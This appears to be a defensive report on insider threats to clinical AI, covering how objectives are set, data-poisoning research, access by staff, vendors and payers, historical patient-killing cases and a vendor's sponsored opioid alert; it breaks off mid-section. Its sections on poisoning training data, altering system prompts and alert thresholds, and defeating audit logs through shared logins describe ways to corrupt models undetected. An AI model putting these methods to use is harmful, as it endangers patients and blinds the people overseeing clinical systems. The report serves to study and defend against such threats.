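# Insider manipulation of clinical AI toward lethal outcomes

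## What a clinical AI aims for, and who inside can change it

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs or makes decisions about a patient's care or coverage. Most American hospitals now run some of it inside their electronic records, where it estimates which patients will deteriorate, suggests treatments and drafts notes. Payers (insurers and public programmes such as Medicare) use it to help decide what to pay for. Every system has an objective, which is whatever its makers built or trained it to achieve. Some of these objectives can affect end-of-life decisions, since a high predicted risk of dying can lead a doctor to ask whether treatment should continue.

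That raises the security question of whether an insider could change what a clinical AI aims for, so that it favours withdrawing care or hastening death, and whether anyone would notice. An insider is a person or firm with legitimate access to a system, which here means hospital staff, software vendors and payers.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of an insider manipulating clinical AI toward lethal outcomes. In Karolinska Institutet's interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), the researcher Farhad Abtahi discussed data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change how a model behaves. He was not suggesting that it was already happening in health care, and he described the attacks in the underlying paper as hypothetical.

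Nothing public indicates that a case has occurred, but one could have gone unrecognised. Patients and families are often the first to spot harm in a hospital, but *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Duke University, 2026) points out that clinical AI is largely invisible to them and that existing safety monitoring has trouble detecting its risks. The American patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its error-reporting network to AI only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

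### Four kinds of clinical AI

Risk scores are the most common kind. The End of Life Care Index, from the records company Epic Systems, estimates whether an adult patient will die within a year. It adds up weighted values for demographics, laboratory results, existing illnesses and medications to get a single number, LP. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−LP)) converts LP into a score, which Epic reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Hospitals use the score to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a person would want if they became too ill to say.

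In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) tested Epic's index on Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer. Of the 484 patients whom the index rated high risk, 186 (38%) died within a year. The team measured an AUC of 0.73, while Epic had reported 0.86 for cancer patients. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is a coin toss.) Epic warns, in documentation that only its customers can read, that the index may suit cancer patients less well because it has no reliable data on cancer stage.

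Treatment advisers recommend a particular action. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a hospital where an AI raises an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a protocol turns the alert into an order to give fluids. The software only makes a prediction, but the nurse at the bedside receives the prediction and the order as a single instruction.

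Language-model assistants write and summarise text. The most familiar is the AI scribe, which drafts the note of a patient's visit. By 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Scribes make documentation mistakes that are hard to detect and can lead to medical errors, as Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reported. The assistants have also moved beyond notes. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, built a composite nurse from the experiences of real ones, and part of her shift goes on looking for errors in AI-generated orders. (Their inventory leaves out older bedside scores that add up points by rules experts fixed in advance. Those fall outside clinical AI in the sense used here too, because they do not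 learn from data.)

Coverage algorithms help a payer decide whether to fund care. A current example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states on January 1, 2026, and requires advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private technology companies review the requests, and Medicare's administrators invited them to use AI. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim.

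### Where an objective comes from

A clinical AI's objective comes from several places, some of them outside the software.

The most basic choice is the outcome that a model predicts. Epic chose death within a year, for all adults. Another developer might choose death within six months, or a costly readmission, which would rank the same patients in a different order. Any recommendation about treatment comes from what the hospital attaches to the score, not from the prediction of death itself.

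Some systems learn by reinforcement, which means they are trained to maximise a numerical score calculated by a rule called the reward function. If a sepsis system earns points when patients survive, the number of points for survival relative to its other rewards affects which patients it treats and how aggressively.

Language models get much of their behaviour from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many adapt an open one. During fine-tuning, people may also score the model's answers, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer that scored well. Whoever picks the examples or rates the answers therefore sets part of the objective,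 knowingly or not. Experiments with medical models suggest that a small number of bad examples can be enough to corrupt one.

Written instructions are simpler still. The firm or hospital that deploys a language model usually starts every conversation with a standing text that sets the model's role and limits. Changing that text changes the model's behaviour at once, without any training.

Another setting is the alert threshold, the score at which a clinician sees something on the screen. Epic counts 45 and above on its index as high risk, a cut-off it chose so that about a quarter of the patients above it would die within a year. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* (Eygnor, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pennsylvania hospital network where the alert fired at 30 in emergency departments. The patients studied, some of whom qualified through intensive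 care instead of the alert, had an average score of 37.6, which is medium risk in Epic's bands. The network had good reason to include more patients, since it wanted to find people who had never recorded their wishes. Still, the example shows that changing the threshold changes which patients are treated as "high risk", even when the model stays the same.

Finally, insiders can distort care without changing the software, by changing the targets that staff must meet. If managers measure a ward by how many flagged patients have a documented end-of-life conversation, the ward will produce the documents, whether or not the conversations took place. Eygnor and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Their first electronic count treated a living will as present when staff had only ticked a box to say they had asked about one, and a manual audit revealed the error.

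### Who can reach it, and why they might

Security researchers disagree somewhat about how much access hospital staff have. In *SoK*, a survey of security research on health-care AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) say that clinicians and nurses can enter patient data and read the result but cannot see how the model works. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, they list radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel, data analysts and research coordinators as people whose ordinary jobs let them contribute training data.

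Both can be right. A nurse cannot open the model, but what the nurse writes in a chart today may help to train next year's version. The harder thing to judge is how often hospital notes do feed back into training, and that varies with the vendor and the contract. As a rough guide, access tends to look like this:

| Source of the objective | Hospital staff | Vendor | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Only for models the hospital builds | Yes | For its own coverage models |
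| Reward function | Only for models the hospital builds | Yes | For its own coverage models |
| Fine-tuning examples and ratings | Indirectly, through notes and feedback | Yes | For its own coverage models |
| Written instructions | Technical staff, where the product allows it | Yes | For its own coverage models |
| Alert threshold | Technical staff and committees | Sets the default | For its own coverage models |
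| Staff targets | Managers | Seldom | Through payment terms |

The best-documented motive for clinicians to manipulate a clinical AI is financial gain, which favours more care where a hospital is paid per procedure. Chang and colleagues suggest that a dishonest practitioner would manipulate a model to justify unnecessary treatment or support false billing. They cite a US prosecution of 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. An insider pushing for less care would need another motive. Abtahi and colleagues include deliberate harm to patients, sabotage of an institution and hostility to a particular population among the possible goals. In one of their scenarios, an insider corrupts old triage records so that an AI later gives some groups lower priority for ventilators in a shortage. They rate their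 confidence in that scenario as low.

Vendors have by far the most technical access. Chang and colleagues note that security researchers nonetheless tend to model them as "honest but curious", meaning that a vendor might look at patient data but will not alter the model. That assumption leaves out much of the risk discussed here. A vendor can have commercial reasons to bias a product toward what its paying customers want, and one employee with a grievance could act without the firm's knowledge.

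Chang and colleagues think payers may have the strongest financial incentive but limited access, so they would probably need a partner. The limit on access applies to software inside a hospital but not to a coverage algorithm, because the payer owns or contracts for the system and writes the terms.

Few security studies of health-care AI examine risk prediction, the category that includes scores like Epic's, which are closest to end-of-life decisions. In Chang and colleagues' survey, about 2% of the studies dealt with predicting disease risk, while 41.1% dealt with diagnosis from images.

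### Insider threats in health care

Security specialists usually sort insider threats by intent. A malicious insider misuses access for gain or to do harm. A negligent insider breaks a rule or makes a careless mistake without intending harm. A coerced insider acts under pressure from someone else, for instance through blackmail or debt. The distinction affects defence because training may help a careless employee but does little to stop a determined one.

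Health care has recent examples of malice and, probably, of negligence by insiders. A British hospital worker received a caution for trying to sell a royal's medical records (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*). At Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool, and the system had to alert 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The review *Sociotechnical Cybersecurity Framework for Securing Health Care From Vulnerabilities and Cyberattacks* identifies human error as a major source of weakness and attributes it to insecure habits and low investment in staff skills.

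The best recent totals are British. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) on November 12. Health organisations had by then sent it over 300 reports of unauthorised access that year, and its chief executive wrote to more than 200 health leaders that day to ask for personal assurances about their safeguards. Regulators see only part of the problem. *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026), from IBTimes UK, reports that National Health Service trusts had investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them, about 14%, to the ICO. The law does not require trusts to refer every breach, so the gap does not prove that they concealed any.

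These numbers mostly describe people looking at records or passing them on, and there is no comparable count of people altering models. They do show that staff abuse legitimate access to clinical systems fairly often, and that outsiders hear about a minority of the cases.

Hospitals may also be losing track of which AI systems they have. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported a survey in which 72% of health-industry leaders said that AI tools or agents were going into use without the IT department's formal approval. The digital-security company Imprivata commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result. Even at half that rate, many hospitals would struggle to identify who had changed an AI's instructions, because they would not know the AI was there.

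### Withdrawal of care and hastened death

Withdrawal of care means stopping life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator or dialysis. It is lawful when it follows the patient's wishes or interests. In the United States, the Supreme Court assumed in *Cruzan* (1990) that a competent adult may refuse such treatment. The Patient Self-Determination Act, a federal law passed the same year, required hospitals to tell patients about their right to record their preferences. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Bland* (1993) that doctors could stop tube-feeding a man in a permanent vegetative state because continuing did not serve his interests.

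In this report, a death is hastened when an act or omission brings it forward and the patient's wishes and condition did not justify doing so. The same act, such as a doctor turning off a life-support machine, can be justified or not depending on what the patient wanted and how ill the patient was.

This matters for detection because stopping treatment is often right. More than 530,000 people die in the UK each year, over half of them in hospital, and many go through aggressive treatment that they did not want and that could not help, according to the study protocol *Evaluation of Electronic Palliative Care Coordination Systems to support advance care planning*. For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, researchers interviewed 19 cancer clinicians about a model that predicts death within six months. The clinicians saw value in earlier conversations,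 time for patients to put their affairs in order, and fewer aggressive procedures at the end of life. They also worried about the model's accuracy as treatments change, and about distress if someone broke the news badly.

If aggressive treatment falls after a hospital installs such a tool, the tool could be working as intended or, in the early months, could have been manipulated. Counting deaths may not show which, because many of these patients are expected to die soon anyway. In the Stanford cancer group, 23% died within a year. If interference moved a death from the tenth month to the second, the one-year death rate would not change.

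Patients' wishes are often unrecorded, which limits the obvious remedy of comparing each decision with what the patient wanted. Among the 9,321 high-risk emergency and intensive-care encounters that Eygnor and colleagues examined, 94.6% had no living will on file and 98.7% named no health-care proxy, the person who decides when the patient cannot. Some families will have had paper copies that the electronic search missed. Even so, a reviewer working from those charts could seldom tell whether a withdrawal had matched the patient's wishes.

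### Manipulation, mistakes and open cost control

A system can push toward a patient's death without anyone intending it. In the sepsis case from the AI Incident Database, a charge nurse told a colleague named Hart to follow the alert and give fluids to a patient with compromised kidneys. Hart refused because fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding volume. By that account, nobody acted in bad faith. The alert created urgency and the protocol specified what to do, so a sound clinical objection came across as disobedience.

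Open cost control is a different case. WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, is publicly intended to cut spending that Medicare considers wasteful. Its rules also contain safeguards, as Hanson noted: software cannot refuse a request without a clinician checking the refusal, and the company earns nothing from a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal. Even with these safeguards, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) described widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. But the incentive is public, and people can argue about it, appeal against it and vote on it. The programme is still only partly open, since the digital-rights group EFF had to sue to get its records.

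Deliberate manipulation, by contrast, needs a person who knows what the change will do and hides either the change or its purpose. This is rarely clear from the model's outputs alone. A model might under-treat some group because of poor training data, a badly chosen target or sabotage, and Abtahi and colleagues warn that planted errors could pass for the disparities hospitals already expect. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as who changed the threshold and when, what they told colleagues, and who paid them.

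One situation fits none of these categories well. A manager learns that a model steers certain patients away from intensive care because of an unintentional error, and leaves it uncorrected because beds are short. The manager hasn't changed the software, but the deaths it causes from then on would be hard to call accidents.

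## Charles Cullen, Gosport hospital and Novus hospice: insiders and patient deaths

Insiders have harmed patients for decades without using AI, and their cases are the best available evidence of how such harm begins and why it continues. Charles Cullen, an American nurse, killed patients in secret and changed jobs when employers grew suspicious. At Gosport War Memorial Hospital in England, staff shortened hundreds of lives by following the ward's routine practices. At Novus, a hospice company in Texas, an accountant with no medical licence helped decide which drugs patients received, and Medicare's payment rules influenced which patients he wanted.

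### Charles Cullen and his ten employers

Cullen worked as a nurse in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from the late 1980s until 2003. He pleaded guilty to murdering 29 patients and attempting to murder six others, and told investigators that he might have killed up to 40. In 2006 a New Jersey judge gave him 11 consecutive life sentences, and a Pennsylvania court added more.

Cullen had ten employers in about sixteen years, nine of them hospitals and one a nursing home. The first, Saint Barnabas Medical Center in New Jersey, was investigating tampering with its medical supplies when he left in January 1992. Warren Hospital hired him soon afterwards. In 1993 a 91-year-old patient there, Helen Dean, told her son that a male nurse had given her an injection she was not supposed to have. She died the next day. Her son complained, the hospital and the county prosecutor investigated, and Cullen passed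 a lie-detector test. He then worked at Hunterdon Medical Center and Morristown Memorial, which dismissed him in 1997 for poor performance. A nursing home in Pennsylvania dismissed him the following year over how he had handled medication.

Cullen still found work, partly because hospitals were short of experienced nurses willing to work nights in intensive care. Former employers risked a lawsuit if they gave a bad reference, so many personnel departments would confirm only a job title and dates of employment. Each hospital knew about its own incident but little about the others, so every new employer saw an experienced nurse with no record of serious trouble.

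The clearest missed chance to stop Cullen came at St. Luke's Hospital in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. In June 2002 his colleagues found medication hidden on the unit. The hospital traced it to him but let him resign with a neutral reference. Seven nurses who suspected he had been killing patients went to the local district attorney, whose office dropped the case about nine months later for lack of evidence. By then he was working at Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey, and he later admitted to committing 13 murders there.

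Somerset had better evidence than any of the earlier hospitals, partly because it had newer equipment. Its computerised drug cabinets recorded which nurse requested which drug, when, and for which patient, and its electronic records system separately logged who opened each patient's chart. In July 2003 the director of New Jersey's poison-control centre reviewed four unexplained cases and warned the hospital that somebody on its staff might be poisoning patients. Managers investigated internally and did not call the county prosecutor until October, and Cullen killed five more patients between the warning and the call.

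*The Good Nurse* (2013), by the journalist Charles Graeber, reports that the hospital told detectives the cabinets kept only 30 days of data, but the manufacturer told them the older entries still existed. Those entries showed Cullen requesting drugs that his patients had not been prescribed, and the chart log showed him reading the records of other nurses' patients. Neither log proved murder, since a nurse can have innocent reasons for both. The detectives asked Amy Loughren, a colleague and friend of his, to read the printouts, and she could tell which entries made no clinical sense. She then wore a hidden microphone to a meeting with him. Police arrested him in December 2003, and he confessed. He later agreed to plead guilty and help identify victims if prosecutors did not seek the death penalty, so no jury weighed the logs.

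Cullen said he wanted to end suffering, but that is hard to accept as the whole explanation because some of his victims were recovering and expected to go home. New Jersey responded to the killings with a law, often called the Cullen Law, that requires health-care employers to report certain kinds of misconduct to the state and to answer truthfully when another health-care employer asks about a former worker.

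### Gosport: harm as the ward's routine

Staff at Gosport, a small community hospital on the south coast of England, did not need to hide what they were doing. Some of the hospital's older patients had come for rehabilitation after a fall or an operation. Its doctors used anticipatory prescribing, in which a doctor authorises a drug in advance and nurses decide later when to start it. This can be good practice for someone close to death, because the patient doesn't have to wait in pain for a doctor to arrive at night. On the Gosport wards it became the usual treatment for people whose condition did not call for it.

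In 1991, night nurses told managers that patients who were not in pain were receiving strong opioids and that staff were not trying milder treatment first. Their union, the Royal College of Nursing, became involved, and managers held meetings about the complaints, but the prescribing continued for most of the decade. Families began to ask for a proper investigation in the late 1990s, after Gillian Mackenzie went to the police about the death of her mother, Gladys Richards, in 1998.

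The government eventually appointed the Gosport Independent Panel, chaired by James Jones, a former Bishop of Liverpool, which reported in 2018. Its *Summary and conclusions* explains that the panel worked from more than a million pages of documents, including patients' medical records. It began with 163 patients whom families and others had brought to its attention. Key records were missing for 58 of them. In 71 of the other 105 cases, the panel found evidence that staff had used opioids without an appropriate clinical reason.

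That proportion, about two-thirds, worried the panel enough to look beyond the complaints. It sought the records of all 2,024 patients it knew had died in the hospital between 1987 and 2001, and found 1,564 of them. In a wider group, 1,043 patients had notes with enough information to judge, and 385 of those patients showed the same problem. Adding them to the cases in the earlier group gives the panel's total of 456 patients. Allowing for missing records, the panel concluded that staff had probably treated at least another 200 patients in the same way.

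The figure from the wider group is more revealing. Well over a third of those patients had received opioids without a good reason, although their deaths were not the ones that first prompted the inquiry. Relatives may have had no way of knowing, because little looks odd about an elderly person dying in hospital after receiving a painkiller. The notes at Gosport also often contained the kind-sounding phrase "please make comfortable".

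The Gosport Independent Panel described an institutionalised regime and a culture of shortening patients' lives. It was not asked to decide on criminal or civil liability and did not. It named the bodies that had failed to protect patients: the hospital's senior management, the wider health service, the police, local politicians, the coroners, the Crown Prosecution Service (which decides on criminal charges in England) and the regulators of doctors and nurses. Earlier experts had each seen only part of the evidence because none had access to the full range of medical records.

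Richard Baker, a professor who had reviewed the deaths of Harold Shipman's patients, completed an audit of Gosport hospital for the government in 2003. He found that the use of opiates before death had been almost routine and had almost certainly shortened some lives. The government did not publish his report until 2013.

Comparing nurses' shifts, which is often how suspicion of a single killer starts, would have revealed little at Gosport because every shift followed the same practice. Comparing the ward with its own past would also have revealed little once the practice had lasted a few years. A hospital that installs a clinical AI given the wrong goal could face a similar problem, since the software would treat patients the same way on every shift and its effects would gradually become part of the normal death rate.

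Criminal investigation has been slow. Hampshire's police force investigated three times without a prosecution, according to the BBC's *Gosport hospital drug deaths* (2023). Kent Police, the force now in charge, says a new inquiry, Operation Magenta, began under outside officers in September 2018 and became a full investigation in May 2019.

As of November 2025, the date of the latest public update, police had told 101 families that the evidence in their relatives' cases did not meet the test for prosecution (Mitchell, 2025, *No charges over 101 deaths at Gosport War Memorial Hospital*). The wider investigation continues. Officers were reviewing more than 750 patients' records, had taken 1,200 witness statements and were still sending files to the Crown Prosecution Service. They had 29 suspects, 24 for alleged gross negligence manslaughter and five for alleged health-and-safety offences.

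Some families now put more hope in inquests, where a coroner examines how a person died without deciding anyone's guilt. Three patients, including Gladys Richards, will have new inquests after a High Court ruling, according to Leigh Day, the law firm that represents their families. Leigh Day (2025) argued that preparations for other inquests should not have to wait until the police finish their investigation.

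Most of the suspects face questions about negligence. None of those counted in the police figures faces a murder allegation, even though the panel found that the practice had shortened more than 450 lives. It is difficult to show that any one person intended a particular death when harm is routine and widely shared.

### How Medicare's hospice cap works

Novus had a financial motive. A hospice cares for people who are expected to die soon and treats their symptoms instead of trying to cure their illness. Medicare, which mainly insures older people, covers this care when two doctors certify that the patient will probably live six months or less. A patient who chooses hospice gives up other Medicare-funded treatment for the terminal illness.

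Medicare pays the hospice a daily rate for each enrolled patient, whether or not anyone visits that day. A patient who needs little care and lives a long time can therefore be very profitable. Congress limited this with a cap on what each hospice may receive in a year:

maximum payment = number of patients × cap amount

MedPAC's *Hospice services* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the 2026 cap amount as $35,361, or about 178 days of routine home care. Medicare applies the limit to the hospice as a whole, so one patient can stay for a year without putting the hospice over the limit if others stay for a few weeks. If the hospice's total payments exceed the limit, it must repay the difference.

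Dividing $35,361 by 178 gives an average of about $199 a day. Suppose a hospice has 100 patients in a year and they stay 220 days each. At that average rate it collects about $4.37 million, its limit is $3.54 million, and it owes Medicare roughly $830,000. Now suppose it enrols one more patient, who dies after 20 days. That patient brings in only about $4,000 but raises the limit by the full $35,361, so the hospice can keep some $31,000 more of what it earned from everyone else. (The real daily rate is higher for the first 60 days and lower afterwards, which changes these sums a little.)

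A hospice below the cap gains from each additional day a patient lives. Once it exceeds the cap, it cannot keep payments for further days on existing stays, and it gains most from new patients who leave quickly. Medicare's rules do not distinguish between patients who die and those the hospice discharges.

MedPAC estimates that about 28% of hospices exceeded the cap in 2023, although they cared for only about 8% of hospice patients. Half of the hospice patients who died in 2024 had been enrolled for 19 days or fewer, so a provider with an ordinary mix of patients stays far below the cap. These figures are not evidence that the hospices over the cap hastened anyone's death, but the cap does mean that some hospice managers each year would be better off if their patients' stays were shorter.

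### Novus: what investigators alleged and what courts established

Bradley Harris, an accountant, founded Novus in 2012 with his wife, Amy. The fullest account of the business is in *United States v. Little* (2023), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling on three of his co-defendants. Novus looked for patients whose diagnoses would qualify them for hospice but who were not about to die. Staff without medical training enrolled them using forms that doctors had signed in advance. This earned a lot of money, but Novus exceeded the cap in 2012 and 2013, and by the middle of 2014 it was over by millions of dollars.

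The judges wrote that the company needed patients who would die quickly or whom it could discharge within 90 days. The evidence at trial concerned the second group. Harris made a deal with the owner of another medical company, who provided a login to its patient database. Harris and a nurse, Tammie Little, searched the database for people with suitable diagnoses, enrolled them, and discharged them when the company no longer needed them. One of those patients was still alive seven years later. Staff delivering a cane to that patient were told not to use the word "hospice".

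According to NBC Bay Area, an FBI agent had alleged in a search warrant affidavit that Harris regularly told nurses to give patients overdoses to speed up their deaths. The agent linked this to the cap and wrote that one employee refused, but did not state whether the other patients had come to harm.

Prosecutors included only part of that allegation in the charges. The Justice Department's *Sixteen Individuals Charged in $60 Million Medicare Fraud Scheme* (2017) alleged that excessive doses had in some instances caused serious injury or death. But it gave a different motive, saying Harris wanted records that would justify billing for continuous care, which Medicare pays at a higher rate. *Hospices Fight Fraud Rep In Wake Of Texas Overdose Allegations*, in the trade newsletter Eli's Hospice Insider, noted that the indictment left out the claim about hastening deaths because of the cap. The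 indictment did quote text messages in which Harris allegedly complained that a patient was still alive and, after she died, congratulated the nurse.

Harris pleaded guilty in 2021 to health-care fraud and conspiracy. According to the Justice Department's *Novus Hospice CEO Pleads Guilty to Healthcare Fraud*, he admitted billing for services that Novus did not provide and for patients who did not qualify. He also admitted using blank, pre-signed prescriptions to supply strong drugs without a doctor's input, and recruiting new patients to avoid exceeding the cap. He later testified that he and the nurses chose patients' drugs and doses, according to the Justice Department's *13 Novus Healthcare Fraud Defendants Sentenced to Combined 84 Years in Prison* (2022).

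A judge sentenced Novus's CEO to 13 years and three months in prison and ordered him to repay $27.6 million. He did not admit to hastening anyone's death, as Eli's Hospice Insider's *Novus CEO Draws 13-Year Prison Sentence* noted at the time. Two doctors, Mark Gibbs and Laila Hirjee, went to trial and received 13 and 10 years. Little received 33 months. The jury convicted all three of fraud. It also convicted Gibbs of conspiring to obstruct Medicare's proceedings and Hirjee of unlawfully distributing a controlled drug, but none of the convictions was for causing a death.

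The overdose allegation therefore remains unproven. It could still be true, since prosecutors often prefer charges they can support with documents, and it is very hard to prove that a drug rather than the illness killed a hospice patient. Novus can be cited as evidence of fraud that put patients at risk, but not as a proven case of killing for profit.

When Little argued that her patients had only benefited, the Fifth Circuit answered that hospice is a different kind of care and that wrongly placing people there risked depriving them of treatment they needed. A false prognosis could therefore harm patients even if no one gave them an overdose. This part of the case is the closest to clinical AI, because hospice doctors sign a form predicting death within six months, and several models now in hospitals make much the same prediction.

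### Studies of convicted health-care killers

Three cases can't show what is typical. The broadest survey is *Serial Murder by Healthcare Professionals* (2006), by Beatrice Crofts Yorker, Kenneth Kizer and colleagues, who searched news and court records from 1970 onwards. They found 90 health-care workers in 20 countries who had been prosecuted for serial killings of patients. Courts had convicted 54 by the time of writing, and many cases were still open. Nursing staff made up 86% of those prosecuted and doctors 12%.

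The split between nurses and doctors is weaker evidence against nursing than it looks, because nurses greatly outnumber doctors, spend more time alone with patients and handle most of the drugs. The victim counts are more worrying. The 54 people were convicted over 317 deaths, but investigators linked them to 2,113 suspicious deaths. Some of the difference must be ordinary deaths that came under suspicion only in hindsight, and some is probably because little can be proved once a body has been buried or cremated.

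Motives vary, and killers' own explanations are unreliable. Niels Högel, a German nurse, pushed patients into medical crises so he could impress colleagues by reviving them, and many died. In 2019 a court convicted him of 85 murders. As in Cullen's case, a hospital that had become uneasy about him, in Oldenburg, let him leave with a good reference, and he kept killing at his next job in Delmenhorst. Seven of his former superiors later stood trial for failing to stop him and were acquitted in 2022.

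*In Search of the 'Angels of Death'*, by Elizabeth Yardley and David Wilson, looks for warning signs among 16 nurses convicted of murdering patients in hospital. The most common was a higher number of deaths on the nurse's shifts. This sign can badly mislead, because some nurses work more nights or look after sicker patients. The study also cannot show how many innocent nurses have more deaths on their shifts, because its sample includes only convicted killers.

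The time to detection ranges from weeks to decades. Beverley Allitt, an English nurse, attacked 13 children in 59 days in 1991 before police identified her. Cullen continued for fifteen years and Shipman for more than twenty. Allitt worked on a small children's ward where sudden collapses were rare, whereas Cullen often worked among intensive-care patients, whose deaths were less surprising, and he kept moving between hospitals. The patients' expected death rate probably affects detection more than the killer's skill does, though these figures leave out anyone who was never caught.

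### From the bedside to software

An insider who manipulated clinical AI would have almost the same kind of legitimate access that Cullen had. Opening drug cabinets was part of his job, just as hospital software is designed to accept changes from the analyst who maintains its alert thresholds. Thousands of nurses handle drugs in a large hospital group, but perhaps only a few dozen staff can alter a model's settings, which ought to make an investigation easier.

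Logs would make an investigation easier only if they identify the right person. Somerset's logs were useful because Cullen used his own login. Prosecutors alleged that doctors at Novus routinely gave their logins to other people, who then created and signed orders in the doctors' names. An auditor reading those logs would have seen a physician making medical decisions. Shared administrator accounts would make a clinical AI's logs unreliable in the same way.

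An insider manipulating clinical AI would also be dealing with frail patients. Cullen, the Gosport wards and Novus all dealt with people whose deaths could pass as natural, and tools that predict death select such people. Trust in records would also help the insider. Medicare pays hospice claims automatically and checks later, if at all. The case against Hirjee rested partly on forms saying she had examined patients on dates when witnesses testified she was in Hawaii or Mexico. The evidence of her travel came from outside the medical record. If an insider could alter a risk score and the chart showed only the altered figure, a reviewer would also need an independent source, such as a copy of the original laboratory results.

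People may be even more reluctant to suspect a colleague when the harm comes through software. Melley (2026), in *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies*, reported that in September 2026 a public inquiry into the English hospital where Lucy Letby worked criticised staff who had not passed suspicions on to managers. Letby maintains her innocence, and the inquiry did not review her convictions. Hospital colleagues at least know who was in the room, but when a model gives strange advice, the natural explanation is a bug, and a technician may well fix it without asking whether someone put it there.

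An insider who manipulated clinical AI would not need to be near the patient, which would make the attacker harder to identify but would put off some killers. Helen Dean could tell her son that a male nurse had come into her room, but a patient would not see a risk score being changed. The person responsible may have changed it months earlier from another building, so no pattern of shifts would point to anyone. A killer like Högel wanted an audience, which changing a setting in an office would not have given him, so people with that motive seem unlikely to turn to software. Money and pressure on beds can motivate people who are nowhere near the patient, so Novus and Gosport are better guides to the danger than Cullen is.

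The other large difference is scale. Cullen admitted to 29 murders in about fifteen years, roughly two a year. If a hospital group's model flagged 5,000 patients a year as close to death, and someone's hidden change led doctors to stop treatment wrongly for 1% of them, that would be 50 hastened deaths a year. These would be spread over many wards, and most of the doctors involved would see one or none.

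That calculation assumes that doctors accept the change. Cullen could kill a patient by himself, but a corrupted score is only a recommendation, and a clinician who examines the patient or talks to the family may reject it. The Novus scheme got round this obstacle by paying doctors about $150 for each false order they signed without looking. An insider who tampers with software might not need to bribe anyone if busy clinicians accept its advice out of habit. The threat therefore depends heavily on how often they do so, which will differ between a risk score that prompts a conversation and a coverage algorithm whose refusal takes effect unless someone appeals.

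If the hospital or vendor has kept the old version of a model, investigators can run the old and new versions on the same patients' data and count the recommendations that change. Investigators at Gosport had no comparable test, because they couldn't repeat a patient's last week with a different prescription.

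## Practice Fusion: a software vendor that sold influence over clinical alerts

Practice Fusion, a health-records company in San Francisco, took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and built an alert that encouraged doctors to prescribe the maker's drugs. Unlike Novus, which paid doctors to approve false orders, Practice Fusion neither paid doctors nor told them that it was influencing them.

Tens of thousands of medical practices used Practice Fusion's free software. Part of the company's income came from drug companies that paid it for clinical decision support (software that shows clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations during care). The fullest agreed account of the opioid deal is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in return for a deferred prosecution. The charging document, the Department of Justice's *Information*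 (2020), quotes more of the emails and makes some claims that the company did not admit. Both documents use the name "Pharma Co. X" for the opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin and pleaded guilty to its part later in 2020.

### From sales pitch to alert

The two companies began talking in autumn 2013. One early idea was a tool to check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including any history of substance abuse. They dropped it and instead developed an alert to increase sales. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion sales representative was warned in an internal email that showing doctors a banner was marketing, but letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had "legal implications".

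In March 2015, Practice Fusion's staff visited Purdue's headquarters with another proposal, this one based on the "brand objectives" of three extended-release opioids. Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses as public alarm about opioids grew. Extended-release opioids act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release versions. Purdue's target patients included those who had never taken opioids and those taking immediate-release ones, which earned the company less.

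Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra sales. The employee who made the forecast told colleagues to leave it out of the written proposal and explain it in person. Another employee wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study" while getting money from Purdue's commercial budget. Purdue's marketers made their own estimate, which was more cautious but still predicted a profit.

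The contract took effect on March 1, 2016, and was worth $959,700. Under its terms, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But in its notes of the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

### Marketers set the clinical criteria

Purdue's director of e-marketing, who was not a physician, influenced nearly every part of the alert's design. According to the Department of Justice, the director chose the pain questionnaire with the marketing team, helped define chronic pain and had to approve the rules that triggered the alert. When Purdue's head of marketing asked for a mock-up before approving the funding, Practice Fusion's account director added extended-release opioids to the draft as a treatment option.

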